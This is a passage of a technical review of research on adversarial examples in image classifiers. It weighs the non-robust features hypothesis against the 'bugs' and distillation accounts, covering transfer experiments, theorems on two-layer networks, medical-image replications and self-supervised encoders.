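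After a ResNet-18 had fitted 99.9% of the training labels on 10,000 of these images, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The same kind of network was robust after one pass through the training data. Nakkiran's explanation is that the network first learns the right boundary and then has to accommodate the mislabelled images. A black square labelled "white" lies among thousands of black squares labelled "black", so the network's output has to change very steeply around it.

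It is less obvious why this should affect almost every test image. Two black squares with independent noise will nearly always differ by close to 0.2 in at least one of their 3,072 pixel values, so a perturbation of 0.01 cannot turn a test image into a copy of a mislabelled one. The network must have become fragile even far from the mislabelled images.

Existing theory covers only part of this. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, considered data concentrated in a fairly small number of tight clusters. With enough training images, every cluster contains a mislabelled one, so for any classifier that fits all the labels, each image in the cluster is a short step from a wrong answer. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, dropped the assumption about clusters. They proved that at least a quarter of inputs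 are vulnerable, with probability 1 − δ, once the number of training images reaches

(8N/η) · log(2N/δ)

where η is the share of wrong labels and N is the number of balls, each with a radius of half the perturbation budget, that it takes to cover the data.

The guarantee that fitting wrong labels makes a classifier fragile requires a number of training images that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that it would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ images for MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.2, yet networks trained on 50,000 digits with some wrong labels already become fragile. Paleka and Sanyal also proved that no guarantee covering all data and all classifiers can be much better, because on some data a classifier can fit every wrong label and stay robust. Much of the fragility must therefore come from how neural networks in particular fit wrong labels.

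Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the squares as a demonstration that bugs can arise from overfitting. They also pointed out that standard networks do not become vulnerable on this problem without label noise or overfitting, and took this as more evidence that the dataset matters. Both points are fair. But correcting the labels or stopping training early, which fixes the problem for the squares, doesn't seem to be enough for photographs. Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but removing noisy labels did not by itself make networks robust. Paleka and Sanyal's experiments also suggest that human labelling mistakes do less harm than the same number of random ones, which makes ten per cent random noise a harsh test.

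Nakkiran did not report whether adversarial examples for the squares transfer. Two networks trained on the same mislabelled squares might become fragile in the same directions, and adversarial examples would then transfer between them without a predictive pattern. If networks trained on separate samples also shared adversarial examples, the non-robust features hypothesis could not explain why.

### Incomplete, or confirmed?

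Nakkiran concluded that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well". The word "abundant" is justified, since the altered attack succeeded on about 99% of images. Ilyas and colleagues revised their paper to accept that these examples do not exploit non-robust features. In the same revision, they cited the result as support for their account of transfer, because the examples did not transfer and a new network could not learn from them either. Engstrom and colleagues added the set to their plot of five architectures and reported that it fits the trend, although its surrogate and attack differ from those used for the other points.

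These positions are compatible because they concern different claims. The hypothesis fails as a complete theory of vulnerability, which it was never meant to be, but Nakkiran's experiment somewhat strengthens it as a theory of transfer. The experiment kept the architecture fixed and changed only the perturbations, unlike the comparison of five architectures, and both transfer and learning collapsed.

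Nakkiran's second term removes anything that affects the ten other networks' predictions, whether or not it is predictive of the true class. Suppose ordinary PGD perturbations contain both patterns that help classify new photographs and quirks that fool every ResNet-18 but are useless for learning. The altered attack would remove both, so transfer and learning would vanish together even if the shared quirks had caused most of the transfer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that predictive patterns contribute to transfer, but poor evidence of how much they contribute. Adversarial examples that transferred widely but were useless for training a new network would be a much more serious problem for the hypothesis than examples that neither transfer nor help with training.

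### Telling bugs from features one example at a time

Nakkiran's results describe whole sets of deliberately constructed examples. It is harder to sort the examples from an ordinary attack into those that transfer and those that don't. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* argues that whether one example transfers depends only on the two models' decision boundaries, which depend on the training set, the learning algorithm and possibly the random starting weights. It concludes that there is no practical way to predict whether a given example will fool a specific model without knowing all of that model's parameters.

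That claim seems too strong. Someone who knows only the training data and the architecture can use Nakkiran's attack to make an example and predict, with about 99% reliability, that a new ResNet-18 will not give the target class. The claim is more plausible for ordinary PGD examples, which transferred 52.1% of the time under the L-infinity budget in the same experiment.

Crawford and colleagues avoid predicting the behaviour of any single model. They average the outputs of the four other networks that they trained in the same way as the attacked one, and measure how far the perturbation moves that average:

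score = JS( average output for x, average output for x′ ) / typical JS between the two classes

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The denominator is the average JS for pairs of ordinary images, one from the original class and one from the class the attack aimed for. A score near 1 means the four networks' outputs for the altered dog and the original differ about as much as their outputs for a dog and a plane. A score near 0 means the change barely affects their outputs, and Crawford and colleagues then treat the example as a bug.

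They read the score this way because of the retraining result above and because of how they trained their networks. During training, they applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to the images. These alterations push a network towards patterns that survive them, so an adversarial example built from those patterns should also survive them. With an L-infinity budget of 16/255, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept their target label after such alterations, compared with 3.9% of examples made with Nakkiran's attack. The attacked network went back to the true label for 85.7% of the Nakkiran examples.

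Both checks used examples designed not to transfer. Crawford and colleagues did not relabel the low-scoring examples from an ordinary attack and train a network on them, so it is still an assumption that those examples are bugs of the same kind.

### How common are bugs under an ordinary attack?

Crawford and colleagues applied the score to 100-step targeted PGD attacks on ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10. They tested a standard network, an adversarially trained one, and one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that scored below 0.05. A dash means they gave no figure for that budget.

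| L-infinity budget | Standard | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% | – |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% | – |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 2.3% |

In every column, attacks exploit bugs less and non-robust features more as the perturbation budget grows. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change to the input than exploiting a non-robust feature, and that gradient attacks tend to exploit these features once the budget is large enough.

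The percentages are shares of successful attacks, and few attacks succeed at 1/255. At that budget, the standard network's accuracy fell from 94.1% on ordinary images to 66.5% under attack, so the attack worked on roughly 28% of images, and bugs accounted for about 14% of all images. At 3/255, accuracy fell to 3.7%, and bugs accounted for about 29%. As a share of all images, bugs first become more common as the budget grows, then almost disappear by 8/255.

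The share at 1/255 also depends on the threshold. It is 23.1% with a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.05, and 64.3% with 0.10. Crawford and colleagues say that bugs and feature-based examples probably lie on a continuous spectrum. Some of the "bugs" at 1/255 may be feature-based examples that score low because the attack changed a real feature only slightly. If an image was already close to the attacked network's decision boundary, a small change could alter that network's prediction while the other four networks stayed confident and their probabilities hardly changed.

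The SAM network gives the most useful result for the original dispute. SAM removed most of the bugs, and accuracy at 1/255 rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the smallest perturbation that could exploit the features had an average L2 length of 0.38 for both the SAM and standard networks, compared with 1.61 for the adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the SAM network was right on only 0.6% of images, no better than the standard one. As one would expect from Engstrom and colleagues' argument, fixing many of the bugs still left the network almost defenceless against slightly larger perturbations.

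Crawford and colleagues also used the score to ask why standard training on D_R, the set of images optimised to match a robust model's activations, gives only partial robustness. Their own network trained this way had 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. If D_R had removed the non-robust features and left the network vulnerable to bugs, most of the successful adversarial examples should have had low scores, but only 6.4% were below 0.05. The network had apparently learned non-robust features again from images that were supposed to lack them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset alone does not determine which features a network will use, because features also depend on how the network processes its input. This is in some tension with the idea that non-robust features are properties of the data alone.

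### Failed transfer is usually not a bug

The two sets of results suggest that not every adversarial example that fails to transfer is a bug. At a budget of 8/255, Crawford and colleagues classed 0.1% of successful PGD examples as bugs. At the same budget, 47.9% of Nakkiran's ordinary PGD examples failed to make a new network give the target class. The experiments used different ResNets and different numbers of attack steps, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. Most of the examples that failed probably did move the features other networks use, but either did not move them far enough or led the new network to a different wrong answer.

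At very small perturbation budgets, bugs could explain many more of the failures. This is a second reason, besides partly shared features, to expect transfer to improve as perturbations grow.

The score is less informative about transfer between architectures. All four comparison networks have the attacked network's architecture and training procedure, so a pattern that only ResNet-50s respond to would get a high score but might have no effect on a VGG-16. A quirk that every ResNet-50 shares but that is unrelated to the labels of new photographs would also count as a feature. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to score the same examples with several architectures and then train new networks on the ones that only ResNet-50s respond to.

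## Is the relabelling result only distillation of the model that made the perturbations?

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The relabelling result is distillation in one sense, because a trained network determines the perturbations, so a new network that learns to predict the labels from them also learns something about the old network. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the result is a special case of distillation, and successfully trained networks on wrongly labelled images that had not been perturbed. But a distilled network can classify new photographs only if the source model had learned something true about them, so this account is mostly compatible with the non-robust features hypothesis. Later theorems about simple networks support parts of both accounts. They show that the new network copies the source model, and that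 what it copies is built from the source model's training images.

### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, which gave it 62.5% accuracy on the training images and 63.1% on the test images. He then relabelled all 50,000 training images with the network's predictions and kept only the 18,768 it had got wrong, so every label in the new set was false, though the images were unaltered. A new ResNet-18, trained on this set from fresh random weights, classified 49.7% of the ordinary test images correctly. Its margin over guessing was about three-quarters of the first network's.

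The wrong labels are informative because the first network's mistakes are not random. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a moderately accurate network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such mistakes learns the same association, which is correct often enough to improve its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

The images don't even have to come from the same task. Wallace trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits, to 99.1% accuracy, and had it label the Fashion-MNIST training images, which show clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these labelled images then classified 91.04% of the MNIST test digits correctly, or 94.5% when Wallace normalised the clothing images with MNIST's mean and variance.

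Wallace demonstrated the mechanism with adversarial examples in two dimensions. He drew 32 random points in a square, gave each a random label from two classes, and trained a small network until it classified all 32 correctly. He then moved the points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate to change the network's answers, and trained a new network on the moved points with their new, wrong labels. The new network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Random guessing would do at least this well about 1% of the time. Each moved point lies on the other side of the first network's decision boundary and has the label that network assigns there, so together the points show where the boundary is.

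The labels in that example were random, so they contained no pattern that could help classify new points. The new network had recovered part of what the first one had memorised. Distillation can therefore pass on quirks as well as useful features, and showing that a new network learns from adversarial examples is not enough on its own to tell which of these it has learned.

### How good are the replies?

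Engstrom and colleagues replied that the effect also occurs between networks with different architectures, whose weights do not correspond, so the new networks must have acquired features rather than weights. They said that their hypothesis describes exactly this distillation of features, and that ordinary training could even be seen as distilling the features used by the people who labelled the photographs.

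This rules out the copying of weights, but Wallace had claimed only that the new model partly recovers the original model's features. Both sides agree that features pass between the networks, and the remaining question is whether those features are properties of the photographs or only of the source model.

Their better argument, which they also use against the view that adversarial examples are bugs, is that an imitation can do well on new photographs only if what it imitates also works on them. The CIFAR-10 test images were new to both networks, unlike the 32 points in the square. Distillation therefore explains how the second network gets information from the first, but some of that information must be about the data.

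That argument succeeds, but it does not show that the features are non-robust. A green background is a robust feature, and Wallace's experiment with unaltered images does not favour fragile patterns over visible ones. Wallace is right that a network can learn from false labels without perturbations, but it could not do so on the shifted-target set, which provides the evidence for non-robust features.

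Engstrom and colleagues also doubted that a deep network's labels are enough to recover it. In d dimensions, d + 1 random points labelled by a linear classifier can determine that classifier. Deep networks have a far larger VC dimension (the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way), so a training set may be too small to single out one network. As evidence, they cite Milli and colleagues, who could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.

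This is the weakest of the replies. The VC dimension covers every function a network could represent, but training finds only some of them, and a new network can score well without matching the old one everywhere. The digit classifier that learned from images of clothes directly contradicts the idea that such labels carry too little information. The failure with random noise suggests instead that the choice of images matters.

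The strongest reply to a simple distillation account uses Nakkiran's adversarial examples that do not transfer. The source model gives almost all of them their new labels, as it does with ordinary PGD examples, but a network trained on them learns almost nothing useful about photographs. Agreement between the labels and the source model is therefore not enough for useful learning. Misleading visible content cannot fully explain the failure, because Crawford and colleagues' random-target version also failed.

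A defender of distillation can answer that a new network copies only the parts of the source model that it can easily learn, and that Nakkiran deliberately used an attack that removed those parts. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the distillation account very similar to the hypothesis, because separately trained networks would tend to share the parts that other networks can easily learn. The two accounts still differ on whether those parts also predict the labels of new photographs.

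### Why a perturbation contains the training data

Gradient descent trains the first layer of a network by adding positive or negative multiples of the training images to each unit's weights. An attacker who computes the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels gets a weighted sum of those weights. The perturbation is therefore partly a sum of training images, even though it looks like noise.

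Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) turned this into a theorem in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. Their network has one hidden layer and sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Its hidden units use leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant γ between 0 and 1. The output weights stay fixed, and training continues indefinitely in infinitesimal steps on a standard loss.

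The demanding assumption is that the N training images x₁, …, x_N are nearly perpendicular to one another. If they all have length R, no two may have a dot product larger than γ³R²/(3N). Under these conditions, an earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues (2023) says that the trained network classifies any input z by the sign of

F(z) = ⟨q, z⟩, where q = Σₙ λₙ yₙ xₙ

Here yₙ is the label of image xₙ, the λₙ are positive weights, and ⟨q, z⟩ is a dot product. The network has a straight decision boundary, and q is the weighted sum of its training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. The shortest way across the boundary is along q, so an attack that aims for label tₙ with an L2 budget of ε adds ε · tₙ · q/‖q‖ to the image.

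Now train a second network on the perturbed images with the labels tₙ. If these images are also nearly perpendicular, the same theorem applies to the second network, with new weights λ′ₙ. Each perturbation contains a factor tₙ, and its label is also tₙ. Since tₙ² = 1, the factors cancel and all the perturbations push the second network in the same direction. It classifies z by the sign of

G(z) = Σₙ λ′ₙ tₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩ / Σₙ λ′ₙ + ε · F(z)/‖q‖

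The first part is what the second network learns from the visible images and their wrong labels. The second part is the first network's score for z, multiplied by a positive number. Whenever the second part is larger, the two networks give the same answer.

With random target labels, the terms in the first part tend to cancel. For a test image that correlates weakly with all the training images, the first part is at most of order d/N, where d is the number of pixel values, while the second is of order d/√N. Under a further technical assumption about how the sums grow, the second network agrees with the first with probability at least 99.99% as N and d grow. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

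### What the first theorem leaves out

The shifted-target set is harder for this theory. With two classes, shifting every label means reversing it. Suppose the training images are exactly perpendicular, have the same length R and divide evenly between the classes, so that all the weights are equal. Write S(z) for Σₙ yₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩. Then

G(z) = ( −1/N + ε/(R√N) ) · S(z)

The perturbations determine the second network's answers only if ε is greater than R/√N. But the condition that keeps the perturbed images nearly perpendicular requires ε to be below about 0.6 · R/√N, so the second network gives the opposite answer to the first on every input. Kumano and colleagues address reversed labels only by also assuming that standard classifiers concentrate on non-robust features. The theorem therefore explains success on the random-target set, so the shifted-target set is the better evidence for the hypothesis.

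The assumption that the images are perpendicular also fails for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. A space of 3,072 dimensions can contain at most 3,072 mutually perpendicular directions. The theorem also implies that every perturbation is the same vector, up to its sign. Real perturbations differ from image to image, and Park and colleagues found that networks learn much less from universal perturbations.

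Kumano and colleagues also proved a version in which the perturbations are added to random noise, so the second network cannot learn from the visible content of natural images. In a test with 10,000-dimensional artificial data, a network trained on 100 perturbed noise images classified 65% of the original data correctly, and one trained on 10,000 reached 99%. The theorem requires the dimension of the data to exceed the square of the number of noise images, so the 99% result is well outside its guarantee.

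On real images, new networks trained on noise with L2 perturbations reached 27.9% accuracy on MNIST and 30.2% on Fashion-MNIST, but only 10.2% on CIFAR-10, which is about chance. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with the same kind of perturbation and random wrong labels reached 77.1%. A new network evidently learns much more from a source model's labels on some images than on others, as the contrast between Wallace's results with clothing images and Milli and colleagues' results with noise had already suggested.

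### Wide networks without perpendicular images

The follow-up, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), dropped the assumption about perpendicular images and used a standard one-step gradient attack, but its result requires a very wide hidden layer. In such a network, each weight barely moves during training, which researchers call lazy training, and almost every hidden unit stays on the same side of its threshold for a given input. This makes the effect of training easy to calculate.

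For the simplest loss, the perturbation of image xₙ is parallel to

(T/N) · Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ + ξₙ

where T is the training time and ξₙ is a remainder that comes mainly from the random starting weights. Φ is a positive number that tends to be larger for similar images, so the training images most like xₙ contribute most to its perturbation. The sum can grow in proportion to T√d, while the remainder stays roughly constant. Longer training and more pixels can therefore make the perturbation more purely a mixture of training images.

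The main theorem compares a source network f, trained for time T_f, with a new network g, trained for time T_g on the perturbations alone with random labels. It approximates the two networks by explicit sums:

f̂(z) = (1/N) Σₙ yₙ Φ(xₙ, z) ⟨xₙ, z⟩

ĝ(z) = (1/N²) Σₙ Φ(rₙ, z) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) ⟨xₖ, z⟩

Here rₙ is the perturbation of image xₙ. With high probability, f and g classify z the same way if three conditions hold. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, they are:

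- |f̂(z)| is greater than 1 + 1/T_f.
- |ĝ(z)| is greater than 1/T_f + (√d/ε)(1/T_g + 1/√N).
- f̂(z) and ĝ(z) have the same sign.

The first two conditions require z to be far enough from both decision boundaries. They become easier to meet as d grows, if ε grows like √d, because the sums can grow with d while the thresholds do not. More training time, more images or a larger budget also help, but none is enough alone. A second version covers perturbations added to the original images, and needs more images to average out their visible content.

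The theorem holds for any data distribution, as Kumano and colleagues say, but its third condition in effect puts a requirement back on the data. If Φ were constant, both sums would be proportional to Σₖ yₖ⟨xₖ, z⟩ and would always agree. With an ordinary ReLU, Φ varies, and agreement is assured only when z correlates with the two classes in a fairly consistent way. The theorem reduces two trained networks to two formulas, so applying it to real photographs still requires checking that the formulas agree on them.

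The required width is also large. For the simplest loss, it grows with d²(T_f + T_g)², and d² alone is about 9.4 million for CIFAR-10. A much smaller width may be enough in practice, since 100 hidden units were enough in the experiments on 100-dimensional Gaussian data. But Gaussian data can be a poor guide. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy on such data even when a very strong adversary has left almost all of its training examples effectively mislabelled. The paper warns that this result does not carry over to CIFAR-10.

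A more basic limit is that the theory covers two-layer networks, whose perturbations contain sums of raw images. It does not describe the more abstract features that deep networks compute, which attacks on them presumably exploit. The first paper also does not address whether the features in a perturbation are robust or non-robust.

### A theorem about features or about copying?

Under both theorems, the second network agrees with the first whether or not the first is right. In the artificial experiment that reached 99%, the original inputs were uniform noise with random labels, so there was nothing to learn that would help with new data. The second network recovered labels that the first had memorised, as in Wallace's square but in 10,000 dimensions.

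Kumano and colleagues present their results as support for the view that perturbations contain class features, but strictly the results are theorems about distillation. They support the features hypothesis only when the classes differ systematically, because the sum of training images then includes the difference between the class averages, which helps to classify new images.

The kernel account of Tsilivis and Kempe makes it clearer where the copied information comes from. An extremely wide network, trained to the end, gives the prediction

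f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y

where X and Y are the training images and labels and Θ is the neural tangent kernel. An attacker can differentiate this formula and compute adversarial examples before anyone has trained a network. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases,

Θ(x, x′) = (1/2 − θ/2π) · ⟨x, x′⟩

with θ the angle between x and x′. This is the same quantity as Φ(x, x′)⟨x, x′⟩ in the wide-network theorem, so the two theories describe the same kind of network.

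Tsilivis and Kempe tested the attack on two-layer networks trained to tell cars from planes. Perturbations from the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as perturbations made on the networks themselves, eventually to 0%. They used networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units and trained three for each dataset from different random starts. On MNIST, the networks' gradients differed very little from one another and were all close to the kernel's. Tsilivis and Kempe regard this as a case of transfer, at least within one architecture, and suggest that it might extend to others because kernels of different depths are closely related.

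A kernel predictor is still a model, but it has no random starting weights and no chance variation from optimisation. In this setting, the information in a perturbation comes from the training data and the architecture, and hardly at all from the particular source network. This counts against the idea that a new network learns only the quirks of one trained model. However, networks trained in the usual way leave the lazy regime, so the result may not hold for a ResNet.

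The kernel account is also relevant to Wallace's first experiment. Wide networks learn the top kernel features first, and *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) proves a version of Tsilivis and Kempe's observation that these features tend to be robust. If a ResNet-18 learns in a similar order, the network that Wallace stopped after two passes through the data would have learned mainly robust features, and its mistakes would have passed on mainly robust features too.

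### Do the two accounts predict anything different about transfer?

Distillation alone does not explain why two networks trained separately on photographs share adversarial examples, because neither learned from the other. Under the features hypothesis, they share them because both learned the same patterns from the data. Distillation is still consistent with the comparison of five architectures, since an architecture that readily imitates ResNet-50 might also share its weaknesses.

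The theorems suggest a case where the difference would be visible. One of the artificial datasets from the wide-network paper has 1,000 examples with 100 coordinates each. Every coordinate has a mean of 0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. If we ignore the variation in Φ and the remainder, a network's perturbations point along the average of yₙxₙ, which is the sum of the true class mean, with a squared length of 9, and sampling noise, with a squared length of about 0.1. If two networks are trained on separate samples, the cosine of the angle between their perturbations is therefore about 9/9.1, or 0.99, and adversarial examples should transfer almost perfectly between them.

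If the labels are random, the class mean disappears and only the sampling noise remains. Two networks trained on separate samples then have nearly perpendicular perturbations, so transfer should fail. Networks trained on the same sample would still share their perturbations, and a new network could learn the sample's labels from either one's adversarial examples. Distillation works in both cases, but transfer across separate samples requires a pattern that recurs in new data.

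Szegedy and colleagues found early on that adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. This is more useful evidence for shared patterns than transfer between networks trained on the same images, which could be due to chance details of the shared sample.

The new network's mistakes could also help to separate the accounts. A network that imitates the source model should repeat that model's particular errors on test photographs, while one that has learned general patterns should share hardly more errors with the source model than with another equally accurate network trained on different photographs. The difference between these two rates of shared errors would roughly measure how much of the learning is imitation.

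## Does the result hold for other data, training objectives and source models?

Researchers have reproduced the relabelling result on medical images and with source models trained in several ways, so it is not limited to CIFAR-10 or to one ResNet-50. How much a new network learns from the perturbations depends on how the source model was trained. Encoders trained without labels learn much less from a standard classifier's perturbations than a new classifier does. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, but its experiments support a narrower conclusion.

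Crawford and colleagues repeated both the feature-matching and relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10. A network trained on their version of D_NR, the set that matches a standard model's activations, classified 81.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 87.68% in the original experiment.

### Medical images

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They attacked a wide residual network using 100 steps of PGD and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and kept only training images that the network had classified correctly. They then trained a new network of the same kind on the relabelled images. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class,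 because the classes differ in size.

The new networks scored well above chance on all five datasets. Accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST, which has nine types of tissue slide, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays in two classes, it was 81.62%, compared with 50%. A network trained on the unaltered PathMNIST images scored 88.55%, so the perturbations alone recovered about 62% of its margin over chance. The random-target set on CIFAR-10 also recovered about 62%, but the two experiments used different norms and budgets, so the match is probably a coincidence.

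The test seems to have been stricter than the original random-target experiment. Ilyas and colleagues allowed the random target to be the true class, whereas Mouton and colleagues describe a training set in which every label would look wrong to a specialist. With only two classes, that means reversing every label. Learning from the visible content of the X-rays would then mislead the model, as in the shifted-target set, so leaked robust features could hardly explain an accuracy of 81.62%. With nine classes, the visible content rules out only one label, so leakage may account for part of the 59.24% accuracy.

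Mouton and colleagues also trained robust networks and tested them on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images with blur, noise, contrast changes, JPEG compression and other corruptions. The table gives balanced accuracy for two of the datasets.

| Dataset and training | Original test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
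| OctMNIST, standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Standard training gave better results on clean images, and adversarial training gave better results on corrupted ones, except on PneumoniaMNIST. Mouton and colleagues attribute the standard networks' sharp decline on corrupted images to non-robust features. The comparison doesn't isolate those features, because adversarial training may protect a network against noise and blur in other ways. More direct evidence is that the networks trained only on perturbations fell to barely above chance on the corrupted images, again except on PneumoniaMNIST. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that training with similar corruptions might have narrowed the gap.

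These patterns may depend on how a hospital produces and stores its images if blur and compression can destroy them. The hypothesis would then predict less transfer between models trained on scans from different hospitals than between models trained on scans from the same one. Artificially corrupting a single dataset can't test this prediction.

### Source models with thick and thin boundaries

Ilyas and colleagues reported that their feature-matching results stayed the same when the new network's architecture differed from the source model's. The source model's training matters more. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, perturbed CIFAR-10 images using a ResNet-56, relabelled each with a random wrong class, and trained a ResNet-20 on them. They used an L2 budget of 2.0, four times the original, and took source models from different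 stages of a 500-epoch training run. They ran the experiment eight times for each source model.

The new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs varied with the source model's training method and how long it had trained. The most informative perturbations came from source models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These models were only 91.8% accurate on ordinary photographs, compared with 94.3% for source models trained in the standard way, so a more accurate source model does not necessarily produce more informative perturbations.

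Yang, Khanna and colleagues explain the differences by the thickness of the source model's decision boundary. To measure it, they draw a straight line from a training image to an adversarial example made from it. Let g be the model's probability for the first image's class minus its probability for the adversarial example's class. Then

thickness = average of ( length of the line × share of the line on which 0 < g < 0.75 )

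A model has a thin boundary if it switches abruptly from one confident answer to another. Training without weight decay made boundaries thinner, while mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images with blended labels, made them thicker. A new network learned less from a source model's perturbations when the source model had a thicker boundary. Yang, Khanna and colleagues take this to mean that a thick boundary removes non-robust features.

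Yang, Khanna and colleagues' formula for a linear classifier shows that thickness alone cannot be the cause. If the classifier has weights w and its probability is given by the logistic function, the thickness is ln 7/‖w‖, or about 1.95/‖w‖. Doubling every weight and the constant term halves the thickness but doesn't move the boundary. An L2 attack that uses its full budget still adds ε · w/‖w‖, so the perturbations are identical and a new network would learn the same thing from them. The training methods must also have changed which patterns the source models used, or how strongly the attack altered those patterns. Yang and colleagues suggest that thicker boundaries are more complex and lead to more random perturbations, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

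The variation matters for the hypothesis because all these source models learned from the same photographs. The data may determine which predictive patterns are available to learn, but training affects how much of those patterns ends up in a perturbation.

The target model's training also seems to affect transfer. Yang, Khanna and colleagues extended mixup by blending photographs with images of pure noise, which they labelled as an eleventh class. This "noisy mixup" produced thicker boundaries than ordinary mixup. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for both attacks. The transferred examples came from a ResNet-110.

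| Training | No attack | Direct attack | Transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 96.0% | 2.0% | 46.3% |
| Noisy mixup | 94.4% | 11.7% | 78.0% |

Attacks computed directly on the noisy-mixup network still fooled it on most images, but adversarial examples made on the ResNet-110 seldom did. The noisy-mixup network may have learned different non-robust features than the ResNet-110 did, or it may have learned the same features but have a decision boundary that takes a larger perturbation to cross.

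### Perturbations from robust models

In the control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, new networks learned little from adversarial examples made with robust source models, but a larger perturbation budget may reach non-robust features that such models still use. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attacked adversarially trained networks with an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and reported that the resulting examples contain learnable non-robust features. The experiment continued standard training on these examples, starting from the attacked network's own weights, and then measured accuracy on unaltered images.

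This is weaker evidence than the original experiment provides. The network could already classify photographs before it saw any relabelled examples, so some of its final accuracy may come from earlier training. A network trained from random weights would have had to learn everything from the relabelled examples.

### What can a model learn without labels?

All of these experiments use supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues, who wrote *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a pattern can be useful for that purpose without being informative about images in general. As an analogy they give the backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in training images to control a model's answers. They propose that a real feature should be useful under many training objectives, and they test four:

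- Supervised learning, with a ResNet.
- Contrastive learning, in which an encoder learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images.
- Masked-image modelling, in which a transformer fills in hidden patches.
- Diffusion, in which a network learns to remove added noise.

The last three use no labels. To turn each encoder into a classifier, Li and colleagues froze it and trained a linear layer on its outputs. They did this for encoders trained on natural images, on a robust feature-matched set and on a non-robust one. Their relative usefulness score is

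accuracy after training on the feature-matched set / accuracy after training on natural images

with the same objective above and below the line. A feature's cross-paradigm usefulness is its lowest score under any of the four objectives. The conference version of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* gives these scores, with Tiny-ImageNet as a second dataset of small photographs in 200 classes:

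| Dataset and features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, the worst case is 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. For Tiny-ImageNet, Li and colleagues give worst cases of 0.134 and 0.672, but the minima of those rows are 0.074 and 0.691, which would widen the gap.

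These ratios are not corrected for guessing, and most of them are too high to be called "useless". The contrastive classifier trained on natural CIFAR-10 images was about 78.5% accurate, so a score of 0.433 means an accuracy of roughly 34%, more than three times the chance rate. The masked-image score of 0.307 also means above-chance accuracy if the classifier it is measured against gets more than a third of natural images right.

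### Why the scores without labels are so low

Starting the images from noise does not explain these results, because the sets behind the table started from other photographs, although the sample images that Li and colleagues display started from noise. The supervised score of 0.914 also fits a photograph start. Ilyas and colleagues found that a supervised network trained on noise-started D_NR images reached only 45.60%, which would be a relative score of about 0.48.

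The photographs create a different problem, because Li and colleagues limited the changes in the non-robust set to an L2 length of 0.5 but set no limit for the robust set. If both sets contain an image labelled "dog" that started as a photograph of a truck, the optimisation can change the robust version until it resembles a dog, while the non-robust version still looks like a truck with faint changes.

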